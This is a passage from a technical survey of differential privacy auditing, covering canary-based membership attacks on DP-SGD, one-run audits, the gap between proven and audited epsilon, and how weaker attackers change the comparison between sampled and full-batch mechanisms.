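| DP-SGD on small random batches | Secret batches, drawn as the accountant assumes | qN gradients per step | Nearly Gaussian if each record enters many batches under heavy noise, otherwise not |
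| Full-batch training | Nothing about batches | N gradients per step | Exactly Gaussian, μ = √T/σ |
| Correlated noise, fixed order | A limit on how often and how closely spaced a record's visits are; the order can be public | qN gradients per step, plus up to b stored noise vectors | Exactly Gaussian, μ = 1/σ, with σ relative to the sensitivity of the whole run |
| Correlated noise with sampling | Secret batches, and visits at least b steps apart for the banded methods | As for fixed order, plus expensive accounting for some samplers | Nearly Gaussian only after many visits per record |
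| Exponential mechanism | Convex losses with bounded differences, and an accurate draw | About n² loss evaluations | On or above a Gaussian curve, and equal to it for quadratic losses |

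## Testing a computed curve with attacks

Every ranking so far depends on curves derived from a proof and computed by an accountant. If the proof has a mistake, or the code does something the proof doesn't describe, the curve is wrong and so is the ranking. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions both kinds of error: a flawed analysis of a standard building block, floating-point rounding errors and badly managed random seeds.

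A privacy audit tests for such faults by attacking the mechanism. A proof gives an upper bound on the leakage and an audit gives a lower bound, so an audit can refute a claimed curve but not confirm it.

### An audit with two thousand runs

The classic audit has five steps.

1. Choose a dataset and one extra record whose presence should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or a photo with the wrong label. Auditors call it a canary.
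2. Run the mechanism many times with the canary and many times without it.
3. Score each output, for example by the trained model's loss on the canary. Use some of the runs to choose a threshold, then discard them.
4. Apply the threshold to the remaining runs and count both kinds of error.
5. Replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit.

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the largest error rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur with, say, 2.5 percent probability. Two such limits, one for each of the attack's error rates, hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. Since no attack can beat the true curve, that curve must, at the same confidence, pass on or below the point given by the two limits.

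Suppose the clinic claims that its count has noise at σ = 1, and therefore μ = 1. An auditor runs the release 1,000 times with the target and 1,000 times without, using the earlier threshold of 121.64. If the code is correct, the auditor should expect 50 false positives and 740 misses, which give upper limits of 6.5 percent on the false positive rate and 76.7 percent on the miss rate. At a false positive rate of 6.5 percent, the claimed curve allows a miss rate as low as 69.5 percent. The audited point lies above the curve, so the auditor finds nothing wrong.

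Now suppose a bug counts the target twice. The false positives stay at 50, but the expected misses fall to 361. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 39.2 percent, far below the claimed 69.5 percent. The audit therefore rejects the clinic's claim at 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't show whether the error is in the proof or the code.

### Why the curve catches more than the budget

The clinic could instead have published its guarantee as ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To test that claim, the auditor converts the two limits α̂ and β̂ into a lower bound:

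$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{1-\hat\beta-\delta}{\hat\alpha}.$$

The bound for the code that counts the target twice is 2.2, so the faulty code passes. A stricter threshold rarely helps. Even with no false positives in 1,000 runs, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 0.37 percent, so the attack would have to catch about a third of the used records to push the bound above 4.4.

That budget is tight only at a false positive rate of about one in two million, where a thousand runs provide almost no information. The claimed curve can also be tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, where the same runs are much more informative.

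Knowing the curve's shape also helps to estimate how much correct code leaks. The point at 6.5 and 76.7 percent implies only ε ≥ 1.3 by itself. If the curve is Gaussian, the same point implies μ ≥ 0.78, which gives ε ≥ 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, closer to the true value of 4.4.

This estimate is only as good as the assumed shape of the curve, but refuting a claimed curve doesn't require assuming a shape. The curve of a sampled step isn't exactly Gaussian, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the curve for the last output of several steps need not be either.

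An audit also tests only the mechanism that the auditor attacks. Wang and colleagues, who found the leak through the batch-size divisor, point out that earlier audits had attacked the noisy sum without the division. Those audits found no violation, but they could not have detected this leak because they left out the step that causes it.

### Auditing in a single run

Training a large model two thousand times for an audit is impractical. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in a single run instead. They flip an independent coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train once, and guess the coin flips from the output, abstaining where they are unsure. The statistics are valid because inclusion is random. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) drops the requirement of random inclusion and proposes a framework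 that needs no training run.

Clopper–Pearson limits need independent trials, but guesses from one run can depend on each other. Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that allows for dependence, but it contains a term that grows with the number of canaries times δ. In a test by Xiang and colleagues with δ = 0.01, the bound was vacuous once there were more than 100 canaries. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that an audit with repeated runs approaches the true value if it has enough runs and the right pair of datasets, while a one-run audit may never do so.

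Xiang and colleagues narrow the gap by using the whole claimed curve. If an output is e^ℓ times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, the best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^ℓ). The curve determines how often each ℓ occurs, so the auditor can calculate how many errors to expect among, say, the 2,000 most confident of 10,000 guesses. If the probability of making as few errors as observed is under 5 percent under the claimed curve, the auditor rejects it and tries one that allows more leakage.

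For plain Gaussian noise, this method reaches the true ε when there are enough canaries. For simulated sampled Gaussian noise, the results depend on the sampling rate:

| Sampling rate | True ε | One-run audit of Steinke and colleagues | One-run audit of Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

These figures use a million canaries. With 10,000, the newer audit certifies 0.29 at the lower rate. Rare sampling makes each coin harder to guess, so the audit recovers less of the true ε at q = 0.1 (82 percent) than at q = 0.9 (97 percent).

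In real training, audits give looser bounds. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 canaries and a target of ε = 8, the newer method gave a lower bound of 4.6 and the older one 1.1. In the same experiments, a target of ε = 2 gave an average lower bound of 2.19, which is above the proven limit. Either the training code leaked more than it should have or the audit overestimated the leakage. The second seems more likely, because a target of ε = 4 gave only 2.34.

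The newer method relies on the assumption that knowing which other guesses were right never makes a guess easier than the curve allows. A mechanism that reveals everything with probability δ violates this assumption, though Xiang and colleagues consider such mechanisms contrived. Their proof also compares each released guess with an average one, although the auditor released it because it was better than average. The result is better supported when the canaries are independent or the auditor releases every guess. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) used the curve earlier and caught a bug in an algorithm's implementation, but its results are tight only for independent guesses.

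*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses. Each canary's score is the sum of the components of all the noisy gradients along its direction. The method fits one normal distribution to the scores of included canaries and another to the rest, then computes ε from the pair that leaks least among those the data allow. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, it certified about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. The 6.7 figure depends on assuming that other records contribute nothing along a canary's direction, and on extending the fitted normal curves far into tails that no canary reached.

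Summing the readings loses evidence about the canary when training uses sampling, but not when it uses full batches. With sampling, the best attacker gives exponentially more weight to large readings, because they probably come from the steps that used the record. A plain sum weights all readings equally and gives μ ≈ q√T/σ. This is too low by the same factor that separated sampled from full-batch noise earlier, which is 1.31 at σ = 1 and 3.7 at σ = 0.5. An audit that uses the sum can therefore make sampled training look safer than noise-only training when the two have the same curve.

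### The gap between proof and attack

Modi and colleagues measured how far practical audits fall short of the proven budget. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a small network on customers' purchase histories, using DP-SGD with independently drawn batches for 100 epochs. Most experiments had a proven ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker could plant an ordinary input, called the canary, and saw only the final model. Each audit used 400 models, half of them trained with the canary.

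For a blank image planted in MNIST, the certified ε depended heavily on the statistics:

| Method | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen and tested on the same models, Gaussian curve assumed | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Threshold chosen on separate models, Gaussian curve assumed | 0.77 to 2.71 | 1.86 to 2.87 |
| Same models, no assumption about the curve | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Separate models, no assumption about the curve | 0.07 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 1.16 |

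The ranges come from setting aside a quarter, half or three quarters of the models to choose the threshold. Only the last row gives a formal guarantee. The first row uses two shortcuts that Modi and colleagues say are common in published audits, including some that reported nearly tight results. For the simpler of two CIFAR-10 networks, the formal method certified nothing.

Part of the gap arises because the proof covers an attacker who sees every noisy update and may choose the canary's gradient directly, and this attacker could do neither. In earlier work that Modi and colleagues summarise, stronger attackers often certified an ε within 30 percent of the proven one, although they used the same shortcuts.

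The choice of canary also affects the result. On CIFAR-10, a mislabelled image gave 0.47, and a canary built along the direction in which the training data vary least gave 2.93.

Much of the gap comes from the small sample. Without assuming a trade-off curve, even an attack that made no errors could certify an ε of only about 4 from 200 models on each side. However much the models leaked, an audit could have come near 10 only by assuming a curve.

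Modi and colleagues also built a defence that widens the gap. In each epoch, it permanently drops the few examples in each class with the largest gradients. They prove that DP-SGD's privacy budget still holds. On MNIST, the audited ε fell from 3.71 to 0, while test accuracy fell from 98.6 to 97.9 percent.

They then broke the defence by giving the attacker control of gradients. The attacker planted 500 records that pushed one way and 600 weaker ones that cancelled them. The filter removed the first group, which left the second group's push uncancelled, and the audited ε rose from 4.4 without the defence to 27 with it. This ε covers the whole planted group, so it doesn't contradict the budget of 10 for one record. An audited ε near zero can therefore mean that the auditor used the wrong attack.

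### Attackers who see less

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), strong assumptions about the attacker, such as access to every intermediate model in DP-SGD, sometimes come from the limits of known proof techniques. Many trainers publish only the last model.

Hiding the earlier models can help a lot in some settings, as theoretical work cited by Modi and colleagues shows, but it doesn't help in general. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, whose audit Modi and colleagues reused, obtained nearly tight results from final models alone by designing the canary's gradients.

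This can happen with a canary whose gradient changes only one weight, which the other records barely affect. With a fixed learning rate, an attacker can recover the sum of that weight's noisy updates from its final value. In full-batch training, this sum contains all the evidence, so hiding the earlier models gives the canary no protection. In sampled training, the sum is weaker evidence than the separate updates would be.

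*Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows everyone else's data but not the target's record, which may have been added. This attacker can calculate the output's distribution without the record but not with it, and so can only check whether the output is unusually far, in any direction, from the value expected without the record.

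For a single number with Gaussian noise, the attacker's true positive rate becomes

$$\Phi(\mu-z)+\Phi(-\mu-z),\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2).$$

At μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, this gives a true positive rate of 17 percent, compared with 26 percent for an attacker who has the record. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true positive rates are 5.8 percent and 9.2 percent, respectively.

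The protection is much greater when the output has many coordinates, because the attacker has to measure the total length of the deviation, which includes noise from every coordinate. In d dimensions, for large d, the attack is about as strong as one on a single number with μ²/√(2d) in place of μ. For d = 50 and μ = 2, this value is 0.4.

Kaissis and colleagues used the weaker attacker to justify adding less noise. At a nominal ε of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67 to 81 percent, and at ε = 10, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 2 points. The lower noise relies on the attacker not having the target's record. If an attacker later obtains it, only the weaker ordinary guarantee applies. This assumption is risky because someone asking whether a particular person was in the data usually knows something about that person.

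### Whether a weaker attacker changes the ranking

No published study appears to have tested whether sampled and noise-only mechanisms with matched guarantees keep the same ranking when the attacker is weaker. Kaissis and colleagues found that sampling increased the weaker attacker's loss of power, but they compared two attackers on the same mechanism. The formulas above suggest that the ranking can shift in either direction, depending on what the attacker lacks.

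Hiding the intermediate models from the attacker favors sampling. An attacker who uses the single-weight canary and sees only the final model still has μ = 1.31 against a full-batch run with the same μ as the running example, an advantage of 49 percentage points. Against the sampled run, μ falls to about 1.0 and the advantage to 38 points. These figures are for one attack, and a better canary might recover more from the sampled run.

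Added noise compares better with subsampling when the attacker doesn't know the target's record. Earlier, the clinic compared counting everyone at σ = 1 with sampling half the patients at σ = 0.634, which gives the same δ at ε = 1. If the unknown record could move the figure up or down by one, the attacker's advantage falls from 38.3 to 20.7 points against the full count, but only from 28.5 to 21.0 against the sampled count. The sampled count was clearly better by this measure, but the two are now nearly equal. The false positive rate below which the sampled count protects less also rises, from 5.3 to about 28 percent.

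With many dimensions, sampling loses its advantage. The attacker's gain over guessing then grows with the square of μ, so halving the chance of inclusion doesn't make up for the lighter noise. In this example, the gain is about 24 percent larger against the sampled release than against the release that counts everyone.
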